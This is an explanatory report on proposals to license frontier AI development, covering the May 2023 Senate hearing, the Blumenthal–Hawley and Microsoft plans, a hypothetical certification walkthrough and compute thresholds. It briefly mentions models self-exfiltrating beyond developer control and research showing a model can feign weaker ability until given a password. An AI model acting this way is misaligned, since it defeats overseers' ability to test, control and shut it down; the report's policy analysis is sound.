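# Licensing advanced AI development, and whether present harms or catastrophic threats should come first

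## The 2023 proposals and the two kinds of harm

AI licensing would require companies to get the government's permission before developing or releasing the most powerful AI models. The idea reached a wide public in May 2023, when the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, recommended it to the United States Senate. Others wanted to pause work on the largest models. These proposals started arguments about whether requiring permission in advance is a sensible way to govern AI, and about which harms governments should address first. Supporters of licensing mostly wanted to prevent disasters that had not happened, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, while many critics thought governments should first deal with the discrimination, fraud and false information that AI was already producing.

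The models in question are frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Their generality matters because a developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with a model that drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions. A bank's credit-scoring system does only one job, and a regulator can ask whether it does that job fairly. The frontier also moves, so GPT-4, OpenAI's best model during the 2023 debate, would not count now.

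### From voluntary standards to a pause

A government can control such models through measures of very different strength. Under voluntary standards, a company promises to test its models but faces no legal penalty if it stops. Registration requires a company to notify the government of itself or its models, perhaps before training begins (training is the long computation in which a model learns from data). A disclosure law requires a company to publish its safety plans and report incidents. None of these measures requires the company to wait for government approval.

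A licence is government permission that a company needs before it may develop or release a model, and the government can refuse it or take it away. This is approval regulation, and it is familiar from medicines, where a manufacturer may not sell a new drug until a regulator accepts the evidence from its trials. Unlike a registered company, an unlicensed one cannot proceed if the regulator does nothing. This puts a large burden on the developer, which is why some people who would accept registration or disclosure object to a licence. A pause is stricter still, because it halts some kind of AI development for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met, however good one company's own evidence may be.

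Two other tools fall outside this scale. Legislators can regulate high-risk uses of AI rather than the model itself. These are uses in decisions that can seriously affect a person, such as hiring, credit, policing or medical care. Courts can also award damages after harm has happened.

### A false accusation and an escaped copy

In May 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, gave senators an example of present harm. A chatbot had falsely claimed that a law professor had committed sexual harassment, and had cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. The example appears in the official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). A model can cause this kind of harm without malice or extraordinary capability, as long as it writes fluently enough for someone to believe it. Other present harms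 arise when an organisation lets software shape a decision. These can be harder to see, because a person who loses a job or a loan may never learn that software was involved.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the same senators that a regulator should look for two capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm. One was the ability to help create new biological agents. If someone who wants to cause an epidemic lacks the training to make a pathogen, a model could supply the missing knowledge, and the harm could reach millions of people who never used the product. The other was the ability to self-replicate and "self-exfiltrate", which means that a model copies itself onto computers its developer does not control. The developer could then no longer end the problem by switching off its own machines.

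These cases call for different remedies. A court can order a company to compensate the law professor, but damages are little use after an epidemic, when the losses may exceed anything the company could pay and no payment would undo them. The argument for requiring permission in advance is therefore strongest when the harm is too large to repair. But a licence designed to prevent epidemics could fail to reduce false accusations, because testing whether a model can help make a pathogen does not show whether it invents accusations.

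### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

By spring 2023 the subject was already in the news, partly because of a March open letter whose signatories wanted a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 16 May the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard from Altman, Marcus, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, opened with a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in a software clone of his voice. He then listed harms that he said people had already seen, including housing discrimination, the harassment of women and impersonation fraud. He said his "biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs.

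Altman proposed in his opening statement that a company should need a licence, and should have to pass tests, both to build and to release a model above some level of capability. He gave more detail when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. A new agency would license any project above the chosen level and could withdraw the licence. It would set safety standards in the form of tests that a model must pass before release, including the test for self-copying. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would then check whether the model met the standards. Altman was less definite about where to set the threshold. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest measure would be the amount of computation used in training. He would have preferred a list of dangerous capabilities, and he wanted start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers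 to remain below the threshold.

Senator Lindsey Graham liked the scheme and compared it to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without permission. Mazie Hirono was more doubtful. She could not picture how a licence would cover such a broad technology, and when Altman recommended labels on AI-generated images, she pointed out that labels need no licensing scheme. Altman agreed. He said his request for licensing, the best known of its kind, was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities), rather than for what models could do that day.

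Marcus also wanted review before release, but for nearly opposite reasons. He said artificial general intelligence might be 50 years away, and most of his examples concerned the unreliability of chatbots already on sale. His model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medicines. Before releasing a product to 100 million people, a company would have to make a safety case, an argument with evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms. Qualified outside scientists would examine it. Marcus also proposed public money for research into more trustworthy AI and an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. He thought the world might eventually need an international body for AI safety, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. His testimony shows that people can have a reason to want prior approval without expecting catastrophe, because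 a product with ordinary faults can do a lot of damage if enough people use it.

Montgomery thought the government should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach she called "precision regulation" in her written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023). She compared AI to a wrench, which can be used on a desk or an airplane, while the rules for each product depend on what it is for. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that recommends restaurants needs lighter rules than a system that supports decisions on credit, housing or employment. For the riskier uses, she wanted companies to test for bias, assess the effects on the public and attest that they had done so, with continued monitoring after deployment. She also wanted people to know when they are dealing with AI.

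Graham pushed her hard on this. She said she did not think the country needed an agency to regulate the technology, since existing regulators could build on the powers they had. When he asked about licences, she conceded that some tools might need one. She explained her reason more clearly to Senator Chris Coons, saying she did not want creating a new body to delay rules for "real risks right now". Coons replied that the existing regulators lacked both money and legal powers. She agreed, which weakens her case considerably, because relying on existing agencies saves time only if they can act. Hirono raised the separate objection that a tool that writes jokes can also write material for election fraud, so a lawmaker who looks only at intended uses may miss the dangerous one. The wrench comparison seems to fit a hiring system better than a general-purpose model.

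Late in the session, Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency. The answers, recorded in Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) for the news site Tech Policy Press, covered much of what was later disputed. Altman worried that regulation might slow American industry and let China move ahead, and that rules a large company could handle might crush a small one. By 8 May 2025, when he next testified in Congress, he was stressing that ill-considered regulation should not slow America's AI efforts, Fortune (2025) reported. Marcus named regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. He warned that the government would appear to act while the burden merely kept small competitors out. Montgomery feared that companies would escape responsibility for the harms they were already causing.

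Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thought American agencies were usually captured by the industries they regulate, and proposed giving injured people a clear right to sue instead. Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits available but noted that they can take a decade. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, told the witnesses that companies would "run circles" around ten new agencies if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

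Hawley also asked about a six-month pause. Montgomery doubted that it was practical, and Altman preferred safety standards to a pause of fixed length. Marcus had signed the open letter but said he supported it in spirit; he wanted to hold back mass deployment without a good safety case. Near the end, Marcus remarked that the participants had hardly discussed long-term risks. Altman said much the same, and thought it right that most of the day had gone to current risks.

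### From the extinction statement to Labour's pledge

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement with a very different emphasis. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war, as Cyber Daily's *AI development should require a license, says UK's Labour Party* (2023) recorded. The statement proposes no policy, so a person could sign it and favour a licence, a pause, more research or nothing in particular. It also does not claim that extinction matters more than discrimination or fraud, although a reader who already thought those harms were neglected could easily take their absence as a ranking.

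In early June, Lucy Powell, culture spokeswoman for Britain's Labour Party, then in opposition, argued that developers should need a government licence before they could work on advanced AI. A body at arm's length from ministers might run the system, as happens with medicines and nuclear power, according to The Spectator's *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023). The regulator's main decision on a drug comes after the company has made it but before it goes on sale, while a nuclear operator needs permission before it builds. Powell's proposal was closer to the nuclear case because the licence would come before the work. It was also stricter than the review before mass release that Marcus had recommended.

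More detailed plans followed in the United States. Researchers published a paper on frontier regulation in July, and by 12 September Blumenthal and Hawley had a legislative framework. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, discussed the framework in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023).

In Britain, the Labour pledge reported in November was milder than Powell's. Labour would make firms report to the government before training models above a capability threshold and carry out safety tests with independent oversight, LBC reported in *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023). A duty to report is much weaker than a duty to obtain permission. The Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, accepted something close to the Center's sentence, agreeing that the risks of AI should be a global priority, but he wanted no new law for the moment and said he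 would not "rush" to regulate. Labour went into the 2024 election promising binding rules for the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models. After it won, the King's Speech setting out the new government's legislative plans gave no detail of those rules, as Bird & Bird noted in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

### Catastrophe first, present harms first, or both

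People who would put catastrophe first argue that such harm cannot be undone. A government can correct a discriminatory hiring system and compensate its victims, but it cannot try again after a disaster that kills a large part of humanity, so the rules have to exist before the dangerous model does. This view leads naturally to licences or a pause for a small number of frontier developers. It also depends heavily on forecasts and on tests that can detect a dangerous model in time.

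Those who would put present harms first start with people who can already show an injury. They usually want strict rules on high-risk uses and better enforcement of existing law, and many would go much further than Montgomery, who spoke for a company that sells AI to businesses. Several critics made a stronger claim in print during 2023, that attention to future catastrophe reduces what is done about present harms. This report calls it the crowding-out claim. Legislators have limited time, and companies may be more comfortable discussing a remote danger than a current complaint. The claim is partly factual, because it concerns where attention, money and legislation go. The hearing of 16 May is some evidence against it, because senators heard a proposal aimed at future systems and still spent most of the day on current risks, but one hearing two weeks before the extinction statement is limited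 evidence.

The remaining position is that one body of law should deal with both kinds of harm. Marcus came close to it when he told Kennedy that safety research had to cover the short term and the long term. Its supporters can argue that the same independent audits and incident reports may reveal biased systems as well as dangerous ones. But the problem Blumenthal raised about money and expertise would be harder to solve, because the regulator would need experts on both credit discrimination and pathogens.

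## How a licence for AI development would work, step by step

Altman described his licence to the Senate in a few sentences, without saying what a company would have to submit or what would happen to one that went ahead without permission. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account of how governments might oversee frontier models, with licensing as the strictest option. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes, a law firm, and the AI developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so several worked for companies that would have to apply for a licence.

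They thought frontier models were hard to regulate for three reasons. Developers cannot predict every ability a model will have, and they cannot reliably stop users from misusing it once it is on sale. The third reason is that models spread. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with enough computing power can copy and run them. Within a week people had posted the LLaMA weights on public websites.

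The regime they proposed has three parts. Experts from industry, universities and consumer groups would write safety standards and keep revising them. Regulators would learn about development from company reports, audits and legally protected whistleblowers. Governments would need a way to make companies comply with the standards. Companies could certify themselves voluntarily, though the authors expected this to be insufficient. A supervisory authority could fine and publicly name offenders, but unlike a licensing body, it would usually act after a company had broken the rules.

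The authors thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and weaker measures look inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also worried that premature rules might become fixed in the wrong form and hold back safety research, and that a shortage of experts would make regulatory capture more likely. Given these reservations, the paper makes a better case for preparing a licence, by writing standards and hiring experts, than for introducing one in 2023.

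### Licensing the release or the training

A government could require permission at either of two points. Under a deployment licence, which is close to the rule for medicines, a company may train any model it likes but needs permission to release a new frontier model widely. It keeps that permission only while it meets the safety standards.

Anderljung and colleagues sketched four possible results of a risk assessment, each with an example from biology. A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions poses no severe risk and needs no extra restrictions. The risk is less certain for an assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person does but produces no new insights, so its developer might limit who receives the weights and monitor it for perhaps 12 months. Another assistant might help to design vaccines but also predict which pathogens could escape them. Its developer could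 release it with safeguards, such as checking customers' identities or allowing only beneficial uses. A model that can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and order its manufacture unaided, should not be released, and the developer should consider deleting it.

That last case shows why waiting until release is risky: by then the dangerous model exists and somebody can steal it. The authors gave this as their first reason for licensing development as well as release. They also pointed out that companies use models internally, and have paid workers test them, well before the public sees them. Some models may never go on sale, because the developer would rather use them to produce inventions and sell those. A development licence could require security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each training run. It would also let the regulator learn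 about new models earlier.

Either kind of licence can be granted for an activity or to a company. An activity licence covers one training run or one release, and works best when the regulator is judging evidence about a particular model. Evidence about security, staff and management is better suited to a company licence, which covers the developer's work more generally. A company licence would mean less paperwork for a developer that updates its models often, but it would give the regulator fewer chances to stop a bad one.

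### What older licences cover

Anderljung and colleagues relied on precedents from air travel, power generation, medicines, banking and research on dangerous pathogens. A year later, Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) set out a much more detailed scheme, taking most of its procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, and some from the FDA. The existing permissions cover quite different things, as the table shows.

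| Precedent | What the government permits or controls | Closest part of an AI licence |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft designs | Production and sale of planes of one tested design | Release of one tested model |
| Aircraft factories | Manufacture at a particular site | Training or running models in a particular data centre |
| Experimental aircraft | Test flights under special restrictions | Training and testing an unfinished model |
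| Medicines | Each phase of human trials, then sale of the drug | Testing in stages, then release |
| Banks | A company's right to operate, which the authority can revoke | A licence held by the developer |
| Dangerous pathogens | Possession, use and transfer of listed agents, with security checks and inspections | Keeping a model's weights secure |

None of these precedents fits closely. The American programme for pathogens starts from a list of agents already known to be dangerous, whereas a developer applying to train a model knows only partly what it will be able to do. The rules for experimental aircraft are probably the nearest precedent for a training licence, because the government knowingly allows a risky test and restricts how people carry it out.

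Salvador's main evidence for the aviation model is that American commercial aviation had two deaths from 2010 until the time of writing, with more than ten million flights a year. This impressive record leaves out accidents abroad, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Aviation regulators also developed their rules over many decades, with many real accidents to learn from, and AI regulators would start without that history.

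### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their plan on 8 September 2023, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023). Their plan, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), is very short and reads more like instructions to whoever drafts the bill.

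An independent oversight body would administer the licences. It would cover companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as the senators' example of GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition. Unlike Altman's proposal, the senators' plan would have covered models already in use. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data handling, and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general. The senators wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff to limit regulatory capture.

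The senators' wording leaves unclear whether companies would need a licence or only have to register. The heading refers to a licensing regime, but the first sentence under it obliges companies only to "register". *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, says that a developer must apply for a licence and receive it. The senators' reference to audits of "companies seeking licenses" supports that reading. They set no deadline for a decision, no result that a model must reach in its tests, and no grounds for refusing or withdrawing a licence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that proper licensing of developers would first require defining its key elements.

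The senators were more specific about present harms. They wanted Congress to prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference. Victims would be able to sue when a model or system breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused other harm that courts recognise. Congress would clarify that Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. Anyone who faced an adverse decision in a high-risk setting would have a right to know that AI was involved and to have a human review the decision. Researchers and consumers would get a public database of models and serious incidents.

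The framework thus combines a licensing body with the lawsuits Hawley had preferred in May. But most of the provisions on present harms could work without any licence, because a court does not need a licensing body to hear a case about a deepfake.

### Microsoft's licensed data centres

Four months before Smith supported that framework in the Senate, he published Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), which sets out a separate plan that divides responsibility by technical layer. The top layer is applications, the products people use, where Microsoft mostly wanted agencies and courts to apply existing law. The middle layer is models, the most capable of which would need a licence from a new agency. The bottom layer is data centres, whose operators would have their own duties.

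The proposal to license data centres covers only AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water supplies and city traffic. The government would decide which systems belong in this class. Developers would have to build in a "safety brake", a means of detecting unintended behaviour and disengaging the system, and operators would have to test it regularly. The system could run only in a licensed data centre, which would have a separate means of stopping it if the safety brake failed. Smith compared this to the elevator brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854 by cutting the cable above a crowd.

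Microsoft also adapted the banking rule that institutions must verify their customers' identities to prevent money laundering. Developers of powerful models would have to know which cloud they were using, and for sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with customers would have to know who they were. Microsoft had an obvious interest in these proposals, since it already operated the Iowa supercomputer on which OpenAI had developed GPT-4 and would have been well placed to qualify for a licence. It said, though, that an infrastructure operator could build its own facility and apply.

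Later versions were more explicit about the models themselves. The Northlines reported that a version for India described a licence "to develop or deploy" a highly capable model, with conditions on security and compliance with export controls. Microsoft offered to help the government define the threshold for requiring one. In October 2023 the company backed a coordinated global licensing regime and described a board it ran jointly with OpenAI to review frontier models before release, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*.

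Microsoft's blueprint differs from the senators' plan mainly on high-risk uses. Blumenthal and Hawley would have licensed developers of facial recognition as well as developers of GPT-4, while Microsoft's blueprint left most applications to existing law. But in September Smith endorsed the senators' licensing regime for both "models and uses" as a sensible balance. Microsoft may have changed its position or expected the details to change in drafting.

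### One model's application

Unlike either plan, Salvador's scheme explains what would happen to a particular model at each step. It is easiest to understand by following one application. Suppose an invented company, Calder, wants to build a model called Heron. It plans to offer Heron to the public as a chatbot and to other companies through an interface on which they can build products. The regulator is Salvador's hypothetical Federal AI Administration, an agency within the Department of Energy.

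Calder first talks to the agency informally, while its engineers are still choosing a design. They discuss which features Calder could show to be safe, and can start designing tests for the unusual features. At the end of this phase, Calder reports how much computation it intends to use. Salvador borrowed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations from a 2023 executive order, and a project below that threshold normally leaves the process at this point. Heron will need three times that many operations, so the agency opens a formal application.

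Calder could lie about the figure. Salvador graded the scheme's problems by depth and called this one shallow, meaning regulators can readily solve it. Few data centres can handle such a large training run, and inspectors could audit them. Cloud providers would also have to identify their customers, which would make it harder for Calder to split Heron's training between two orders.

### Permission to train

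A certification board now takes over. It consists of independent machine-learning experts, senior officials and inspectors from the agency, and any consultants the board asks for. The board decides how closely to supervise the project based on Calder's experience, how new Heron's design is, and how soon Calder wants to release it.

Calder has to submit an application with five parts:

- a full description of Heron, including its design, its training data and where Calder intends to deploy it;
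- a timetable for training, with the exact amount of computation;
- forecasts of what Heron will be able to do at several points during training, each with a range of error;
- the safety measures that will operate during training, with a margin in case Heron turns out more capable than expected;
- the data centres that Calder will use, with evidence that their security is adequate.

The board examines the forecasts most closely because they determine how much safety and security it will demand. Calder has reason to forecast accurately, since overestimating would make it pay for protection it does not need and underestimating could lead the board to halt training later. Once the board has verified the forecasts, safety measures and security, the agency issues a training authorisation, which fixes the design, timetable, computation and permitted data centres.

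An honest forecast could still be badly wrong. A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as developers add computation, but particular skills sometimes appear suddenly, and Salvador conceded that current forecasting methods may miss them. The board may also lack the people to judge the application. The FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, whereas only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government. Salvador graded the staffing problem "blurry", meaning that the evidence does not yet settle how serious it is, and expected that a small number of applications would make the problem easier to manage.

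### Training and the list of requirements

Training a frontier model takes several months. Under Salvador's scheme, Calder saves and tests intermediate copies of Heron during that time, and the agency compares the results with the forecasts. If a result falls outside its forecast range, Calder has to revise its later forecasts and may have to increase security. If Heron matched the best existing models only a third of the way through training and was still improving quickly, the board could stop the run.

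Meanwhile, the agency and Calder prepare for the decision on release. The agency takes the lead on the certification basis, the list of requirements Heron must meet. Calder takes the lead on planning experiments that would show whether Heron meets them. Salvador wanted each requirement to be specific and demonstrable, and the list as a whole to cover every important way the model could do harm.

The list has sections for both present harms and catastrophic threats. For a public chatbot such as Heron, it might set a maximum rate of harmful answers on a standard test of social bias, as well as requirements on catastrophic risk. A model for a few trusted employees might face fewer requirements on bias. The agency can also add special conditions, such as requiring Heron to obey the files that list which parts of a website automated visitors should not access, if the intermediate copies suggest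 that it will be able to use the internet on its own. Salvador's scheme leaves a gap because it certifies the model and not the products that other companies make from it. If an employer built a hiring system on Heron, a good score on the bias test would not show how that system treated applicants.

In aviation, such a list can be very precise. A two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway. The Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the ordinary rules. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier models, and Salvador graded this problem "deep", meaning that the scheme cannot succeed without much more work on it. The drafters might miss a danger that has not yet occurred, or they might cover each danger separately and overlook how two combine. Heron could then satisfy every item on the list and still be unsafe.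 The phase ends when the agency has accepted the list, the plan of experiments and the finished model.

### From test results to a deployment card

Calder now runs the experiments. It has to try hard to bring out Heron's worst behaviour, using methods that would be available to customers after release. Some requirements need only a score, but for a vaguer one, such as adequate protection against misuse, Calder has to write an argument that uses several pieces of evidence to show that Heron meets it.

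The board checks the evidence and the reasoning. The agency gets complete access to the model, including its weights. It can watch experiments, repeat a sample of them without telling Calder in advance which ones, and run its own private tests. If a requirement remains unproven, the board can ask for more evidence. If Heron plainly fails, Calder can retrain it and repeat much of the testing, or apply for a more limited release. For example, Calder might drop the public chatbot and serve only customers whose identity it has checked.

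If the board is satisfied, Calder receives two documents. The first, a deployment card, states where and how Calder may use Heron, and any other deployment is illegal. The card can also require outside monitoring, security at particular sites and an emergency shutdown procedure. The second, instructions for continued safety, sets out Calder's duties after release.

Whether the available tests are good enough to support this decision is a separate question, which Salvador graded as deep. Companies might also deceive the regulator. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, which came to light in 2015 after an employee disobeyed supervisors. Boeing concealed what it knew about unsafe systems during the certification of the 737 MAX. An AI company could do something similar, since researchers have shown that a model can imitate a weaker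 one until someone enters a password. Calder could also get one version of Heron certified and sell another.

Delay is a problem even when everyone behaves well. The median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, but when Salvador wrote, no AI company's lead had lasted more than a year. The scheme saves some time by having the tests planned during training and letting Calder submit results as they arrive. Salvador still doubted that the agency could be both quick and thorough, and classed this problem as deep too.

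### Internal use without permission

The scheme looks weakest between the end of training and the issue of the deployment card. During that time, Heron is on Calder's computers while the board reads test results. Calder's engineers could copy it and use it to work on the company's next model, and customers wouldn't notice because they wouldn't be using Heron yet.

Salvador recognised this danger and also graded it deep. Salvador suggested inspections, and protection and rewards for employees who report violations, and added that a company must train an unapproved model before using it, and that large training runs are hard to hide. But this last point doesn't apply to Heron, which Calder trained with the agency's permission and under its supervision. The offence would be making an ordinary copy and then doing ordinary work on the company's own machines.

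Salvador also expected companies to behave well because they will need approval for later models. This is plausible in ordinary times, since each new model soon becomes outdated and a developer that annoys the regulator could quickly fall behind. The incentive is much weaker if Calder believes that a few months of secret use would give it a decisive lead. Salvador accepted that "extraordinary circumstances" might lead a company to cheat. Unsupervised use would also be most dangerous in those circumstances.

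### After release

Calder does not need to renew its certificate regularly, but it still has duties. Calder and the agency must test Heron periodically with the latest techniques, because users and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of an old model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a light reassessment about every three months. Calder must also report incidents and near-misses, and tell the agency when it plans to retrain Heron against a newly discovered threat. The model can usually stay on the market meanwhile, although a large change would require new tests.

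Inspectors visit Calder and its data centres to check that it is following the deployment card. They might find that Calder has quietly removed a safeguard that made Heron less attractive to customers. Salvador thought the agency would catch some such violations and miss others. Depending on what the inspectors find, the agency can fine Calder, suspend the certificate or revoke it. The FAA has a similar power, and in 2024 it grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft until inspectors had examined them.

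Revoking the certificate works only while Calder controls every copy of Heron. If Heron runs only on machines that Calder manages, Calder can switch it off. If someone has stolen the weights, or Calder has published them, the order binds Calder but doesn't stop other people from running their copies. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to remain able to withdraw a model at short notice, and to avoid publishing its weights until doing so appeared sufficiently safe. They also advised against uses in which a sudden withdrawal would be dangerous, unless strong safeguards were in place.

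## Which models and companies would need a licence

Calder had to apply for a licence because it planned to train Heron with more than 10²⁶ operations. A regulator could set a different threshold, or base it on something other than computation, and that choice determines who needs a licence.

Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, who wrote up a series of expert workshops for CSET in 2023, noticed that people used "frontier" in two senses. Some meant only models near the current cutting edge. Others meant any model above a certain level of risk, even after better models had overtaken it. Toner and Fist thought the first definition more practical, because governments most need to learn about the newest models. But under that definition, a model that can help someone make a pathogen could stop being covered when competitors release better ones, even though it would still be dangerous.

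### Counting the computation

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training above which legal duties apply to a model. For language models, a rule of thumb gives the amount:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and parts of words in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and then only that fraction counts.)

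For a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ operations. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example that also matches the rule, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² operations.

The company's duties would depend on where it sold the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and this one uses six times as many. It would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and in a June 2026 federal draft that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared with them. None of these texts requires developers to get a licence, but a licensing law could use the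 same thresholds.

The EU threshold is only a presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, and may argue that the model is less capable than this would imply. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

Regulators like compute because a developer can calculate it before training begins, as a training licence requires. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but the most suitable one at present.

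### Four kinds of boundary

| Boundary | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations | Very large models, even before training | Small models with dangerous abilities |
| Company revenue, such as $500 million a year | Companies that can afford to comply | Well-funded laboratories that sell little |
| Measured capability | Models of any size that show a known danger | Models not yet trained, and dangers nobody tests for |
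| Classified cyber benchmark | Models that are very good at hacking | Biological dangers and loss of control |

Legislators have mostly combined revenue thresholds with compute thresholds. California imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The federal draft would also exempt any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, however large its model. Revenue thresholds spare universities and start-ups, but they could also miss a laboratory that trains a dangerous model with investors' money before it has a product.

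Measured capability is the most direct basis for deciding which models need a licence, since dangerous abilities are the reason for licensing. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) caution in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to detect them. They also argue that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one would bring it under regulation.

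The United States government adopted a secret capability boundary in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well models carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models". The scheme was formally voluntary, and the order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing.

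A test of this kind can catch a small model that a compute threshold would miss, and secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model that scores just below the line. However, a developer cannot tell whether its model is covered without asking the government, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies alike. By August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) was complaining that the administration regularly prevented releases on "unspecified criteria".

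### Why a fixed compute line decays

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, combines many tests into a single capability score. The first version of GPT-4 scores 126 and took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scores 146 and took about a fifth as many. That 20-point gap is more than twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is about 8 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore falls below the EU line even though it is much stronger than GPT-4, which is above it.

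The American threshold can fail in the same way. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, though it labels that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released about six months later, took little more than 1% of that. The two models' scores are practically identical, at 147 and 148.

Part of such a saving may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability without the computation that produced it. The EU tries to account for this by adding the original model's computation to the new model's total, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). That works when a company distils its own model, but a company that has copied a competitor's answers without permission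 probably does not know how much computation the competitor used, and has a strong incentive not to report it.

Computation spent after the main training run is another problem for thresholds based on training computation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and does better when it has more time. A training threshold does not count the computation it uses to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan noted that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a Californian bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations that the governor vetoed that month. They also doubted that a system of many small models working in parallel is safer than one large model merely because each took less computation to train.

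Developers can also improve a finished model through post-training, a second stage that uses comparatively little compute and often works by rewarding the model for correct answers. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said that the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, so it could add considerable dangerous ability without taking on those duties.

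Caputo (2025) explained that when most progress came from larger training runs, a government could roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources going into it, and prepare. If the gains come from elsewhere, regulators will be much less able to do this, besides missing a few models.

Companies and regulators could also dispute how much computation a model used, including whether to count repeated work twice when a failed run restarts from a saved copy, and whether to count the computation that generated artificial training data. A company near the threshold will prefer the lower total. Toner and Fist compared this to American bank customers who split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 at which banks must report them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles to make such gaming harder without discouraging work that reduces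 risk. Better accounting would help with disputed totals, but DeepSeek-V3.2 would still be below the EU threshold.

### How many models cross each line

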